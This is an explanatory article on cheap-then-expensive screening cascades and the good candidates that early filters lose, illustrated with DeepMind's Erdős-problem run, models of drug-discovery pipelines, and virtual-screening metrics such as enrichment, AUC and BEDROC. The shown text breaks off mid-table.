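# Cheap-then-expensive screening of AI model outputs, and the good outputs that early filters discard

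## How a screening cascade works and why it cannot see what it loses

A screening cascade is a sequence of filters, usually running from cheap to expensive, that cuts a large pool of candidates down to a few. Drug companies have screened chemical compounds this way for decades, and AI developers now screen the answers, proofs and programs that their models produce in bulk. The first filter is a proxy, a quick score or test that stands in for the quality people care about. Candidates that pass go on to a judge, a slower and more reliable evaluator such as a human expert or a laboratory experiment. Candidates that fail normally get no second look, so if the proxy rejects a good one, nobody finds out and the loss is missing from the system's own figures.

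### A funnel of 700 problems

Google DeepMind ran a cascade of this kind on open mathematics problems in December 2025. Thomas Bloom's Erdős Problems database, which tracks the conjectures of the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, listed 700 of them as open at the time. Aletheia, a research agent that runs on the company's Gemini Deep Think model, attempted all 700 between 2 and 9 December. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026) gives the counts.

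Aletheia has a generator that writes a solution, a verifier that checks it in ordinary mathematical prose, and a reviser that repairs the faults. According to *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), the loop runs until the verifier approves a solution or the attempts reach a preset limit. If they reach the limit, Aletheia returns no answer. The verifier is the proxy here, and it let through 212 responses as potentially correct.

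Human mathematicians then reviewed the 212 responses. Most were working outside their own specialism, and they accepted less reliable judgements in exchange for speed, to leave a manageable number for a few domain experts. That pass left 27. In the final tally, 12 of the 212 responses were too ambiguous to grade, 137 were fundamentally flawed and 63 were technically correct. But 50 of those 63 answered a reading of the problem that Erdős had not intended, often a trivial one. Of the other 13, four appear to be new, and nine were for problems that already had a solution in the literature.

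Feng and colleagues write that it would have been "infeasible" for their team to evaluate outputs on every open problem. Their account of the human grading starts from the 212, and they report no grade for anything the verifier turned down, so it is unclear whether anyone read the attempts on the other 488 problems. They later ran Deep Think without the Aletheia loop on 13 problems, and it solved 8 of them using about twice as much compute. Because they chose only problems that Aletheia had already solved, this experiment could not show whether the verifier had rejected any correct proofs.

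Feng and colleagues list six further Erdős problems that other AI efforts solved after the December evaluation. All six were presumably among the 700, and none is among Aletheia's 13, so the pool held more solvable problems than the 13 that came through the funnel. The generator may never have written a correct proof of any of the six, or it may have written one that the verifier or the hurried human screen rejected. Only such a rejection is a false negative, meaning a good candidate that a filter discards.

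### Four cells, two of them empty

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a proxy screens 1,000 candidates of which 50 are good.

| | Good | Bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy passes | 30 | 170 | 200 |
| Proxy rejects | 20 | 780 | 800 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Five rates describe this table:

- Prevalence is the share of good candidates in the starting pool: 50 of 1,000, or 5%.
- Recall is the share of all good candidates that the proxy passes: 30 of 50, or 60%.
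- The false negative rate is the share of good candidates that the proxy rejects: 20 of 50, or 40%. It always equals one minus recall.
- Precision is the share of passed candidates that are good: 30 of 200, or 15%.
- The false omission rate is the share of rejected candidates that were in fact good: 20 of 800, or 2.5%.

The false negative rate and the false omission rate both count the 20 good candidates that the filter rejected, but the first divides by all good candidates and the second by all rejected candidates. The filter can look excellent because 97.5% of the candidates it rejected were bad, yet it rejected two in every five good ones.

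Now let the judge, who for simplicity makes no mistakes, see only what the proxy passed.

| | Good | Bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy passes | 30 | 170 | 200 |
| Proxy rejects | ? | ? | 800 |
| Total | ? | ? | 1,000 |

Precision can still be computed, but the other four rates all need a number from the second row. Recall could be anywhere from 3.6% (30 out of 830), if all 800 rejects are good, to 100%, if none are. The judged data gives no reason to favour any figure in that range, and a team that checks only the outputs that pass the filter can tune a proxy to ever higher precision while recall falls.

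The Aletheia funnel has this shape. Its precision depends on what counts as good. Of the 200 gradable responses, 31.5% were technically correct, 6.5% answered the intended problem and 2% did so in a new way. The choice of standard matters even when a computer checks every step. *From Solvers to Research*, a survey of AI and formal mathematics by Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), stresses that a machine-checked proof can still prove the wrong statement.

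Recall, by contrast, is unknown under all of these standards. If 1% of the 488 rejected attempts contained a sound answer to the intended problem, that would be about five attempts, and the verifier's recall would be 13 out of 18, or 72% (assuming the quick human screen lost none). At 5%, it would be about 24 attempts, and recall would drop to 35%. A small change in the share of sound answers among the rejects changes recall a lot because the rejects far outnumber the successes. Grading a sample of the rejects would narrow the range, and a later section explains how to do that.

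This gap is separate from the better-known one in reports of AI mathematics, where developers announce their successes but not their failures. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) calls announced solutions on their own "a numerator without a denominator". To supply the denominator, Epoch AI, a research group, chose 68 open Erdős problems in advance and reported results on all of them in that paper. Google DeepMind also published its denominator, 700 problems. But the denominator of recall is the number of good candidates in the pool, and publishing the number of attempts does not provide it.

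Outside readers also see only the outputs that passed the filters, so they cannot identify good ones that were discarded. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts from an internal model that had worked on about 4,000 problems. Within days, OpenAI withdrew three of them over a sign error and revised fourteen, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026). Publication exposed bad papers that had passed the filters, but it could not reveal any correct proofs among the unpublished attempts.

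### The ceiling

A judge can choose only among the candidates that reach it. Write *G* for the set of good candidates in the pool and *P* for the set that the proxy passes. Whatever the cascade finally returns lies in *P*, so the good candidates it returns lie in both *P* and *G*, and the recall of the whole cascade is at most

|*P* ∩ *G*| / |*G*|,

which is the recall of the proxy. In the invented example that is 60%. An expert who recognises nine good candidates in ten delivers 27 of the original 50, and a perfect expert delivers 30. No improvement in judging will produce a thirty-first. Every further filter can only lower the figure, by an amount that the next section works out.

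In *Can the Library Speak?*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this for software that picks a mathematical method to help an automated prover. Their library holds 82 methods. In the usual two-stage design, a similarity search shortlists the *m* methods whose descriptions most resemble the theorem, then a language model reorders the shortlist, and all other methods are placed after it. If *k* is no larger than *m*, the first *k* positions contain only shortlisted methods. A useful method that the similarity search ranked too low therefore cannot appear there, whichever model does the reordering. Yuan and colleagues call this the candidate-pool ceiling.

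The paper's selector has no first stage. In a single call, a model considers every method in the library and proposes a concrete use for each. On problems from the Putnam competition, it placed a suitable method among its first five choices 95.0% of the time, against 84.2% for the best two-stage system. On a set of Olympiad-style problems, the figures were 91.7% and 88.3%. The new selector also scores methods differently, so these gaps do not isolate the first stage's losses. In most settings, the two-stage systems were better at getting the first choice right. Dropping the first stage was practical because the model had only 82 short descriptions to read.

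The ceiling holds for a fixed pool of candidates. A system that generates its own candidates can generate more, and another good one may get through. How well that works depends on why the proxy rejected the earlier good ones.

### Random and systematic loss

Generating more outputs is an easy and effective way to avoid losing every good one to random rejections. Suppose a model writes five good proofs of one theorem, and the proxy rejects 30% of good proofs. If the rejections are independent, the chance of losing all five is 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. With ten good proofs, the chance falls to about six in a million.

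Now suppose the five proofs share a feature, such as an unusual technique or a terse style, and the proxy accepts or rejects all five based on that feature. The chance that it rejects the whole set stays near 30%, even if the set grows to ten or a hundred proofs. Average recall is 70% in both cases, so a team could not tell from recall alone which case it was in.

Intermediate cases are closer to the worst case than one might expect. Suppose the proxy rejects 90% of good proofs on a quarter of theorems and 10% on the rest, so the average is again 30%. The chance of losing all five proofs of a randomly chosen theorem is now about 15%, roughly sixty times what it would be if rejections were independent. Nearly all of that risk comes from the quarter of theorems with the 90% rejection rate.

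The Erdős study has an example of a feature that could do this. Five mathematicians graded Aletheia's original proof of problem 1051. Four accepted it and one marked it incorrect, and they still disagreed after debating it. They disagreed about a single step, which the model had justified by appeal to "standard comparison theorems for linear recurrences". Feng and colleagues take the episode as a sign that even expert checking is somewhat subjective, so the judge in a cascade can be wrong too. A verifier with the dissenting mathematician's standard would also make the loss systematic, because it would reject every proof that relied on the same shortcut, however many the generator wrote.

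The errors found in that study were also clustered. Fifty of the 63 technically correct responses failed in the same way, by answering an unintended reading of the question, and Feng and colleagues note that the model tends to answer whichever reading is easiest. These errors are false positives, bad candidates that passed the filter, so they are not direct evidence about the candidates it rejected. But the generator and the verifier both call a Gemini base model, and when a filter's visible mistakes have a common cause, there is little reason to assume that its invisible ones are independent.

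### Why anyone uses a cascade

A filter that discards good candidates can still be worth using, because it can lower the cost of finding each good one. If the proxy costs $1 per candidate and the judge costs $100, judging all 1,000 candidates in the example costs $100,000 and finds all 50 good ones, at $2,000 each. The cascade costs $1,000 for the proxy and $20,000 for judging the 200 survivors, and it finds 30 good candidates at $700 each. With the same $21,000, a team could judge 210 candidates chosen at random and would expect to find ten or eleven good ones. The cascade finds nearly three times as many for the same money, even though it loses 40% of the good candidates.

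In the same example, judging the 800 rejects would cost another $80,000 and recover 20 good candidates, at $4,000 each. That is a waste of money if a good candidate is only one acceptable answer among many, but it is very little to pay for a new drug or the proof of a long-standing conjecture.

The example so far has treated candidates as free to generate. *FrontierMath Erdős* allowed each of five AI systems $300 per problem, and the best of them, GPT-6 Astra, solved 3% of the problems. Constantin reports that the results in OpenAI's October release took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing each. If each candidate in the example costs $300 to generate, judging everything becomes cheaper than the cascade, at $8,000 per good candidate found against $10,700, because the cascade discards 20 good candidates that were expensive to make. If judging a candidate costs $1,000 instead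 of $100, the cascade is cheaper again, at $16,700 against $26,000. A proxy with poor recall therefore saves money only when judging is expensive enough relative to generating.

Expert attention was the scarce resource for Google DeepMind. The machine run took about a week. The human team then needed about 12 days, until roughly 21 December, to reduce 212 responses to 27. At that pace, the same quick pass over all 700 would have taken about 40 days. The slowest step was the literature search that followed, in which specialists checked whether the surviving proofs were new. Feng and colleagues suspect that many researchers would give up some problem-solving power for greater accuracy, given how little time experts have for checking. On an internal set of PhD-level exercises, Aletheia answered fewer than 60% of the problems, but more than 82% of its answers were correct. It still outscored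 Deep Think without the loop at every level of computing power tested.

A proxy is unnecessary when the final judge takes little enough effort to run on every output. Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check a proof line by line, comes close to being such a judge for some mathematics, and Epoch AI had every solution in its study formally verified. Feng and colleagues considered using Lean for the 700 problems but saw two obstacles. Only a tiny part of the research literature exists in Lean, which limits the results a model can build on. An expert must also still read the argument to decide whether the formal statement matches the question Erdős meant to ask.

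## A model of the drug pipeline: how losses add up across stages

If three filters each pass 90% of good candidates and their mistakes are unrelated, together they keep 73% of the good candidates (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Ten such filters keep 35%.

Multiplying the recalls is exact when each one is measured on the good candidates that actually reach that filter. If a team has tested each filter separately on the whole pool, the product is a guess, because the result depends on how much the losses overlap. Three filters that each reject a tenth of the good candidates will together keep 90% if they all reject the same tenth, but only 70% if they reject three different tenths. Multiplying assumes the losses are independent and gives about 73%, which is close to the worst case.

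### The ratio of good to bad

Scannell and Bosley (2016) modelled drug research as a cascade of this kind in *When Quality Beats Quantity*. They wanted to explain why the inflation-adjusted cost of developing a new drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, even though the tools for making and testing compounds became far faster and cheaper.

Their pool starts with some candidates that a regulator would eventually approve and many more that it would not. Discovery, preclinical testing and clinical trials each pass some of both. At every stage the ratio of good to bad candidates, *Q*, changes by the same rule:

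*Q* after = *Q* before × (true positive rate / false positive rate)

The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of good candidates that pass, and the false positive rate is the share of bad candidates that pass. In the earlier example of 1,000 candidates, the proxy passed 30 of 50 good ones and 170 of 950 bad ones, so the rates were 60% and 17.9%. The ratio of good to bad candidates improved by a factor of about 3.4, from 1:19 to 1:5.7. If a judge then passes 90% of the remaining good candidates and 10% of the bad ones, the ratio improves by a further factor of nine, and 27 good and 17 bad candidates remain.

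This ratio is useful for predicting what the next stage will receive, but it doesn't show how many good candidates were lost. A stricter proxy that passed only 3 good and 17 bad candidates would improve the ratio by the same factor while discarding 47 of the 50 good ones. Precision doesn't show these losses either, and Scannell and Bosley note that drug companies often try to maximise it because each surviving candidate costs more at every later stage.

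### What correlation between filters changes

To work out where the rates come from, Scannell and Bosley give every candidate a true quality and a score on each filter. They assume that all of these numbers follow a joint normal distribution, the bell curve extended to several variables. A candidate passes a filter if its score reaches a threshold, and it is good if its quality reaches another. The correlation between a filter's score and true quality is the filter's predictive validity. If *R* is quality and *X*₁ to *X*ₙ are the scores, the recall of the cascade is

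P(*X*₁ ≥ *x*₁, …, *X*ₙ ≥ *x*ₙ | *R* ≥ *r*).

In their main calculation with several stages, one candidate in ten is good, and each filter passes anything that would score in the top tenth of the original pool. Every score has the same correlation with quality and with every other score. Scannell and Bosley report how many candidates a company must screen for each good one it ends up with. Because a tenth of the pool is good, recall is 1 / (0.1 × number screened). (The formula in their glossary has the prevalence upside down, but their results follow the correct version.)

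| Filters | Correlation | Screened per good one found | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 14 | 69% | 69% |
| 4 | 0.9 | 22 | 45% | 91% |
| 2 | 0.7 | 33 | 30% | 64% |
| 3 | 0.6 | 70 | 14% | 66% |
| 4 | 0.3 | 739 | 1.4% | 48% |

The recall of 69% in the first row is based on a recalculated figure of 14.5. The paper's rounded figure of 14 would give 71%. The precision figures for one, two and three filters come from the same recalculation.

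One filter at 0.9 beats two at 0.7 or three at 0.6 on both recall and precision. The last row is the most worrying. That cascade discards more than 98% of the good candidates, but a team could easily take it for a success because nearly half of its output is good, compared with only a tenth of the original pool.

These losses would be even larger if the filters were independent. A single filter at 0.7 keeps 47% of good candidates, so two independent ones would keep 22%, compared with 30% in the table. Three filters at 0.6 would keep 6% if they were independent, compared with 14% in the model. Four at 0.3 would keep 0.2%, compared with 1.4% in the model.

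Part of the difference comes from errors that the filters share. The rest would exist even if their errors were unrelated, because "good" covers a range of quality. Every filter passes outstanding candidates easily but may reject borderline ones, so the losses are concentrated among the same candidates. This makes a later filter look better than it is. The second filter at 0.7 passes 64% of the good candidates that reach it, but would pass only 47% of those in the full pool, because the first filter has already removed many that the second would have rejected.

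Similar filters lose fewer good candidates, but they also improve precision less. Scannell and Bosley find that, with everything else held constant, precision rises as the correlation between two filters falls, but a company has to screen more candidates for each good one it finds. A team that adds a very different second check to its pipeline therefore gains precision but loses recall.

### A tenth of correlation against ten times the screening

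Their best-known result concerns a single filter and a pool where good candidates are rare. Over much of the range they examined, raising predictive validity by 0.1 improves precision more than screening ten times as many candidates does. *Predictive validity in drug discovery* (Scannell, Bosley and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which one candidate in 1,000 is good and the filter accepts only the top one in 10,000. Raising the filter's validity from 0.4 to 0.5 increases the share of accepted candidates that are good from 5% to 10%. To reach 10% without improving the filter, a company would have to screen about 40 times as many candidates and accept only the top one in 400,000.

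This is because scores follow a bell curve, where the required score rises slowly as the cut gets stricter. Tightening the cut from one in 10,000 to one in 100,000 raises the required score from 3.72 to 4.26 standard deviations above average. A candidate's expected quality is its score multiplied by the filter's validity, so at a validity of 0.4, the stricter cut raises expected quality by only about 0.22 standard deviations. Raising validity from 0.4 to 0.5 at the original cut raises it by 0.37.

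The two routes to 10% precision also differ in how many good candidates they discard. With the better filter, the company accepts one candidate from a pool of 10,000 that contains ten good ones. That candidate has a 10% chance of being good, so expected recall is 1%. The pool of 400,000 contains about 400 good candidates, and the company still accepts one with the same 10% chance, so expected recall is about 0.025%. The lower recall may not matter to a company that wants a single drug.

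Scannell and Bosley restrict the result to searches in which at most about a tenth of the candidates are good. When 30% are good, precision stays high even at a validity of 0.4. A better proxy also helps less when the cut is loose. Mellnik and Scannell (2025), in *Tripartite models for estimating the value of drug candidates and decision tools*, model a trial that 39% of candidates pass, although only about 2% are good enough to earn a positive return. Raising the trial's validity from 0.1 to 0.2 increases the chance that a passing candidate is good by a relative 18%, but raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 increases that chance by only 1.5%. Even a perfect test would have a precision of about 6% with a cut this loose. A better proxy therefore helps much less than it does in drug discovery when most of an AI model's answers are right, or when the filter removes only the worst half.

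### When a second filter makes things worse

Scannell and Bosley show that a candidate that passes two filters can be less likely to be good than one that passes only the first. A second filter lowers precision if it closely resembles the first but has little to do with quality.

Suppose, under the same assumptions, that a tenth of the answers in a pool of model answers are good, and that a confident style is unrelated to quality. The first filter's score correlates 0.5 with quality and 0.8 with style. It passes the top tenth of answers, and 32% of those are good. The second filter scores style alone and passes only answers that rank in the top tenth of the original pool. Adding it lowers precision from 32% to about 17.5% and recall from 32% to 10%.

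The second filter would be useless on its own, but here it does harm because an answer can pass the first filter through quality or style, and the most stylish answers needed less quality to pass. In general, among answers with the same first score, a higher second score predicts lower quality whenever the second filter's correlation with quality is lower than the product of the other two correlations (here, 0 versus 0.5 × 0.8).

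The same two filters show why a team should not validate a stage against the stage that follows it. Of the answers that pass the first filter, 56% also pass the second, compared with 10% of answers chosen at random, so the first filter looks excellent by that test. But tuning it to raise the 56% will move it towards style and away from quality. Scannell and Bosley point out that companies check nearly all decisions in drug research against the next step, not against eventual approval. If the first stage has little correlation with approval, it will not raise the share of approvable drugs in the pool, however well its picks do in the next test.

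### The best of 100 outputs

Recall gives every good candidate equal weight, but someone who generates 100 answers may only want the best one. If a proxy keeps ten of the 100 for a judge, the relevant measure for that person is how often those ten include the best answer.

The best of *n* draws from a bell curve lies, on average, about (0.2069 ln ln *n* + 0.942)⁴ standard deviations above the mean, according to *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*. For 100 draws that is 2.50, and a companion formula puts its standard deviation at 0.43. If the proxy's correlation with quality is ρ, the best output's proxy score has a mean of 2.50ρ and a variance of 1 − ρ² + 0.43²ρ². To be in the top tenth it needs a score of about 1.28. Its chance of surviving is therefore roughly

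Φ( (2.50ρ − 1.28) / √(1 − ρ² + 0.18ρ²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Correlation | Best of 100, ten kept | Average output in the top tenth, ten of 100 kept | Best of 1,000, ten kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 32% | 21% |
| 0.7 | 73% | 47% | 47% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 69% | 86% |

The formula makes two simplifications, each of which changes the results by about one percentage point at most. It fixes the cut at 1.28, although the tenth-highest score varies from one set of 100 to the next, and it treats the quality of the best output as normally distributed, although it is slightly skewed. David, O'Connell and Yang (1977), in *Distribution and Expected Value of the Rank of a Concomitant*, worked out the exact theory of how an item with a given rank on one score will rank on a correlated score. They found that large-sample results need only small corrections even in modest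 samples.

The best output is more likely to survive the filter than the average good one because the proxy has to underrate it by more to discard it. A proxy at 0.5 still loses it about half the time. As the last column shows, a larger pool makes that loss more likely if the judge still reviews the same number of outputs. Generating more still helps, because the ten survivors from 1,000 outputs will on average be better than the ten from 100, and so will the best output in the pool. But the gap between the best output the model wrote and the best one the judge saw also widens.

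The chance that all of a team's few best outputs survive is lower than the chances in the table. *Selection using a dichotomized auxiliary variate* describes how Yeo and David calculated in 1984 the probability that the top *s* items on a proxy include all *k* of the truly best items.

### Where the bell curve matters

Scannell and Bosley repeated their analysis with other distributions and described the results as sometimes identical, often similar and sometimes different in predictable ways. Scannell and colleagues later summarized the analysis as showing that quality beats quantity across a wide range of conditions. These results support the general lesson more than the particular percentages, as two invented proxies show.

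The first proxy gives 70% of outputs a score equal to their true quality and the other 30% a random score. Its correlation with quality is 0.7, and its scores, like true quality, still follow a bell curve. The best of 100 outputs survives a top-ten cut 73% of the time (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.1), the same as in the normal model. But the proxy's recall for the top tenth is also 73%, compared with 47% in the normal model. Two proxies with the same correlation can therefore have very different recalls.

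The second proxy is perfect on 99% of outputs and gives a random score to the best 1%. A scorer might behave like this if it had been trained only on ordinary answers. The proxy's correlation with quality is 0.96. Under the normal model, a proxy with that correlation would keep the best of 100 outputs about 99% of the time. This one keeps it a little over 40% of the time, because there is a 63% chance that the best output is in the 1% that it scores at random.

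The correlation between quality and score describes the whole pool, which consists almost entirely of ordinary outputs. Whether a filter keeps the best output depends on how quality and score are related at the extreme, which statisticians study separately. *Concomitants of extremes* (1998), for instance, examines how dependence between extreme values affects the value paired with the largest observation. A high correlation on a general benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a proxy will keep rare, outstanding outputs, and a team that cares about them has to test its proxy on outputs of that kind.

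### Changing the order of the filters

Rearranging a cascade of filters with fixed pass marks changes the cost of screening but not which outputs pass, so it does not reduce the loss of good outputs.

Paranjape, Mandal and Sun (2026), in *Optimality of Sequential Filtering Under Independent Cost and Selectivity Models*, prove that the cheapest order runs filters from lowest to highest *c* / (1 − *p*), the cost per rejection, where *c* is a filter's cost per candidate and *p* is the share it passes. Suppose filter A costs $1 and passes 90%, and filter B costs $2 and passes 20%. A costs $10 per rejection and B costs $2.50. Running A first costs 1 + 0.9 × 2 = $2.80 per candidate, and running B first costs 2 + 0.2 × 1 = $2.20, so starting with the cheapest filter, as is usual, wastes $0.60 per candidate here. The proof works by repeatedly swapping neighbouring filters that are in the wrong order.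 Neither cheapest-first nor most-selective-first beat this order in any of 500 simulated runs with 50 filters each.

The theorem assumes that the filters' results are independent. If they are correlated, a filter's pass rate depends on which others have already run, and the rule may not give the cheapest order.

The same candidates survive whatever order the filters run in, whether or not the filters are independent, because a candidate must pass all of them. But the order changes the recall a team records for each filter. If two filters would both reject a good candidate, the team counts the loss against whichever runs first.

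This no longer holds when a filter makes a relative cut, such as "keep the top half of what is left". Suppose candidates A, B, C and D score 4, 3, 2 and 1 on filter 1, and 1, 2, 3 and 4 on filter 2. If each filter keeps the better half, B survives when filter 1 runs first, and C survives when filter 2 runs first. Many AI pipelines make relative cuts, including the two-stage method selectors that Yuan and colleagues tested, so the order of their filters affects which outputs are lost.

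### Estimating predictive validity

All of these calculations need correlations that hardly anyone has. Two filters and a measure of quality involve three correlations, and four filters and the same measure involve ten. In drug development, as Scannell and colleagues point out, the obstacle is again that the rejects are unseen, because false negatives never enter the clinic.

Pass rates alone don't show how many good candidates a pipeline loses. In Mellnik and Scannell's model, the chance of passing a test does not depend on the test's validity. They put four stages in series, from preclinical work to approval, with validities of 0.5, 0.6, 0.65 and 0.8 and pass rates close to industry averages. About 5% of candidates are good at the start and 38% at the end, while 7.6% of all candidates get through. Those figures imply that the pipeline still has nearly 90% of its good candidates after the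 first stage, 80% after the second, 61% after the third and 60% at the end. With the same pass rates but a validity of zero at every stage, it would keep only 7.6% of them. The 60% figure may be wrong in practice, because the model carries forward only what each stage reveals about quality and so leaves out any errors that the stages share.

Correlations measured on survivors are also misleading. In the normal model, a proxy with a validity of 0.7 has a correlation of only about 0.37 with quality among the candidates in its own top tenth, because their proxy scores are so similar. A team that measures 0.37 in its judged outputs may wrongly conclude that the proxy is poor. It can correct the figure upwards only by assuming that the rejects follow the same bell curve as the survivors.

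A noisy judge also lowers the measured correlation. Drug Target Review describes this problem in medicine, where researchers may have a reasonable preclinical model but measure the human disease badly. If a proxy has a correlation of 0.7 with quality, the judge has a correlation of 0.8 with quality, and their errors are unrelated, the proxy and the judge will have a correlation of 0.56 with each other.

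Scannell and colleagues recommend calibration where companies can afford it. A team runs the test on a set of drugs, including failures, whose value in patients is known and varies widely. The team can then estimate the test's validity directly and check whether the pass mark is in the right place, since even a valid test leads to bad decisions if the pass mark is wrong. Running the same drugs through several tests shows which tests are redundant. The equivalent for model outputs would be a set of answers of known quality that includes some the proxy would normally discard. The sample must be large, because telling a correlation of 0.7 from one of 0.5 with confidence takes hundreds of items.

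Where calibration is impractical, they suggest structured expert judgement, in which experts compare a test with the human disease point by point, covering its biology, its endpoints, the quality of the experiments and the range of cases in which the test should hold. They estimate that for an animal model of Alzheimer's disease, this takes several weeks of preparation and then a week or two for each model. They want the answer as a number with a range rather than a mark out of five, for example a best guess of 0.7 with a 90% interval from 0.4 to 0.8. For a proxy that keeps ten of 100 outputs, the best output's chance of reaching the judge ranges from 38% to 85% across that interval.

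## Virtual screening: what enrichment and early-recognition scores show and hide

Chemists who screen compounds by computer (virtual screening) rarely know a filter's predictive validity. They usually test the filter on a list that includes some candidates they already know are good, and count how many of these it ranks near the top. The scores they use for this apply equally well to a model's answers, where they can also hide the loss of good ones.

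### Docking a library

A docking program starts from the three-dimensional structure of a protein that a drug might act on. It places each compound in a library in the protein's binding site in many positions and shapes, and a scoring function estimates how strongly the two would bind in each. The program then ranks the compounds by their best scores. Maia, Assis and colleagues (2020), in *Structure-Based Virtual Screening*, call the scoring function the main reason for the success or failure of docking tools.

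Only the top-ranked compounds reach the laboratory. In *Structure-Based Virtual Screening of Ultra-Large Library Yields Potent Antagonists* (2020), researchers docked 115 million compounds against two related receptors. They redocked the best 20,000 with more computing effort and took the top 2,000 for each of four protein structures. After grouping similar compounds and removing those that resembled known ones, they chose 155 for testing, about one in 740,000, and the supplier delivered 139.

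The docking score is the proxy in this cascade, and the laboratory test is the judge. The good candidates are the compounds that pass the laboratory test, which chemists call actives.

### Enrichment and recall

Suppose a pool of *N* candidates contains *n* good ones, and a filter selects *k* candidates, of which *h* are good. The enrichment factor is precision divided by prevalence:

EF = (*h* / *k*) / (*n* / *N*).

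Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers, 20 of them good, and the judge has time to read 50. The proxy selects 50 answers, including 10 of the good ones. Precision is 20% and prevalence is 2%, so the enrichment factor is 10, even though the proxy has discarded half of the good answers.

The loss is easy to work out, because

recall = enrichment factor × fraction selected.

Here that is 10 × 0.05, or 50%.

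The enrichment factor cannot exceed *N*/*k* or *N*/*n*, whichever is smaller. In the example the limit is 20, which the proxy would reach by putting all 20 good answers in the top 50. If the judge could read only 10 answers, the limit would be 50, and a proxy that reached it would still discard ten of the 20 good answers. In a pool where half the answers are good, no proxy can score above 2. Blopig, the blog of an Oxford research group, warns against averaging enrichment factors across benchmarks because the factors depend on each benchmark's ratio of actives to inactives.

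When the filter selects exactly 1% of compounds, the enrichment factor equals the recall in per cent. Hagg, Reith and colleagues (2026), in *Molecular function-guided unsupervised similarity-based enrichment for low-data virtual screening*, cite typical values at that cut. The median is about 16.3 for methods that compare compounds with known actives by two-dimensional structure, and 27.8 for methods that compare them by three-dimensional shape. The docking program AutoDock Vina averages 8.09. These figures come from different benchmarks, so they do not show which method is best, but they imply that about 84%, 72% and 92% of the actives, respectively, fell outside the top 1%.

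### Equal AUC, different results

An enrichment factor describes one cut and ignores the order of candidates on either side of it. The ROC curve (short for receiver operating characteristic) covers the whole ranking. It plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the cut moves down the list. The area under it, or AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen good candidate ranks above a randomly chosen bad one. If *r̄* is the average rank of the good candidates, counting from 1 at the top, then

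AUC = 1 − (*r̄* − (*n* + 1)/2) / (*N* − *n*).

A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and a random one has an AUC of about 0.5.

The AUC formula depends only on the good candidates' average rank, so one at the very top can make up for another far down the list, even though a judge who reads only the top never sees the second one. Truchon and Bayly (2007), in *Evaluating Virtual Screening Methods*, concluded that AUC is therefore a poor way to compare methods meant to rank actives early. They call this the early recognition problem.

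Two rankings order the same 1,000 answers, 20 of which are good. Ranking A has ten of the good answers in places 1 to 10 and the other ten in places 391 to 400. Ranking B has all 20 in places 191 to 210. The average rank of the good answers is 200.5 in both.

| | Ranking A | Ranking B |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Good answers in the top 50 | 10 | 0 |
| Good answers in the top 250 | 10 | 20 |
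| RIE at α = 20 | 9.1 | 0.37 |
| BEDROC at α = 20 | 0.55 | 0.02 |

The last two rows are early-recognition scores. Robust initial enhancement, or RIE, gives a good candidate at rank *r* a weight of e^(−α*r*/*N*), which shrinks quickly down the list. It then divides the average weight of the good candidates by the average weight of all candidates:

RIE = [ (1/*n*) Σ e^(−α*rᵢ*/*N*) ] / [ (1/*N*) Σ e^(−α*r*/*N*) ],

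where the upper sum runs over the good candidates and the lower one over every rank from 1 to *N*. A random ranking scores about 1. The largest possible value depends on prevalence, so Truchon and Bayly rescaled RIE to run from 0 to 1 and called the result BEDROC (Boltzmann-enhanced discrimination of ROC):

BEDROC = (RIE − RIE_min) / (RIE_max − RIE_min).

The minimum score occurs when all the good candidates are ranked at the bottom, and the maximum when they are all at the top. A random ranking of the 1,000 answers would have a BEDROC of about 0.06, so ranking B is worse than random by this measure, despite its AUC of 0.81.

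The parameter α sets how strongly the score favours the top of the list. The top fraction *z* of the list holds (1 − e^(−α*z*)) / (1 − e^(−α)) of the total weight. At α = 20, a common choice, the top 8% holds about 80% of the weight. *Estimation of the applicability domain of kernel-based machine learning models* (Fechner, Jahn and colleagues, 2010) lists other settings, with 80% of the weight in the top 5% at α = 32.2 and in the top 1.6% at α = 100.

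As a rule of thumb, α should be about 1.6 divided by the fraction of the list that the judge will see. For the team that redocked 20,000 of 115 million compounds, α should be more than 9,000. At α = 20, BEDROC mostly measures how well a method fills the first nine million places of such a list.

BEDROC does not measure recall, even with a well-chosen α. Ranking A has a higher BEDROC score than ranking B at every positive α, but a judge who can read 250 answers would find twice as many good ones with B. If a team knows how many outputs the judge will read, recall at that number is the more useful figure.

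### Whether AUC is enough

In 2008, Anthony Nicholls published data in which methods with a high AUC also tended to have a high BEDROC. A 2010 review by Geppert, Vogt and Bajorath took this as evidence that AUC is sufficient without special early-recognition scores. AUC does have advantages: it needs no choice of α or cutoff, its expected value does not depend on prevalence, and it uses every good candidate, so chance affects it less than it affects a count of good candidates in the top 1%.

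*Do BEDROC results correlate with AUC* (2016), a blog post that disputes the review, adds that Nicholls "doesn't quite say that". The post accepts that the two scores are highly correlated, with an *R*² of 0.901 in Nicholls's averaged data. But a screener choosing between methods needs to know whether both scores rank them in the same order. This was tested on 28 fingerprints, which encode a compound's structure as a list of features. The fingerprints were ranked by AUC and by BEDROC for each of 88 proteins and 50 repetitions, and the median correlation between the two rankings was only 0.713. Two scores can correlate highly largely because good and bad methods are far apart, even when the scores rank similar methods differently.

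Empereur-mot, Guillemain and colleagues (2015) report such a reversal in *Predictiveness curves in virtual screening*. They ran three docking programs on a test set for the protein RXR. The published enrichment factors are consistent with a set of 770 compounds, 20 of them active, and the counts below assume those numbers.

| Program | AUC | Enrichment in the top 2% | Actives in the top 16 | Share active | Share predicted by the fitted curve |
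|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDock Vina | 0.944 | 26.5 | 11 | 69% | 66% |
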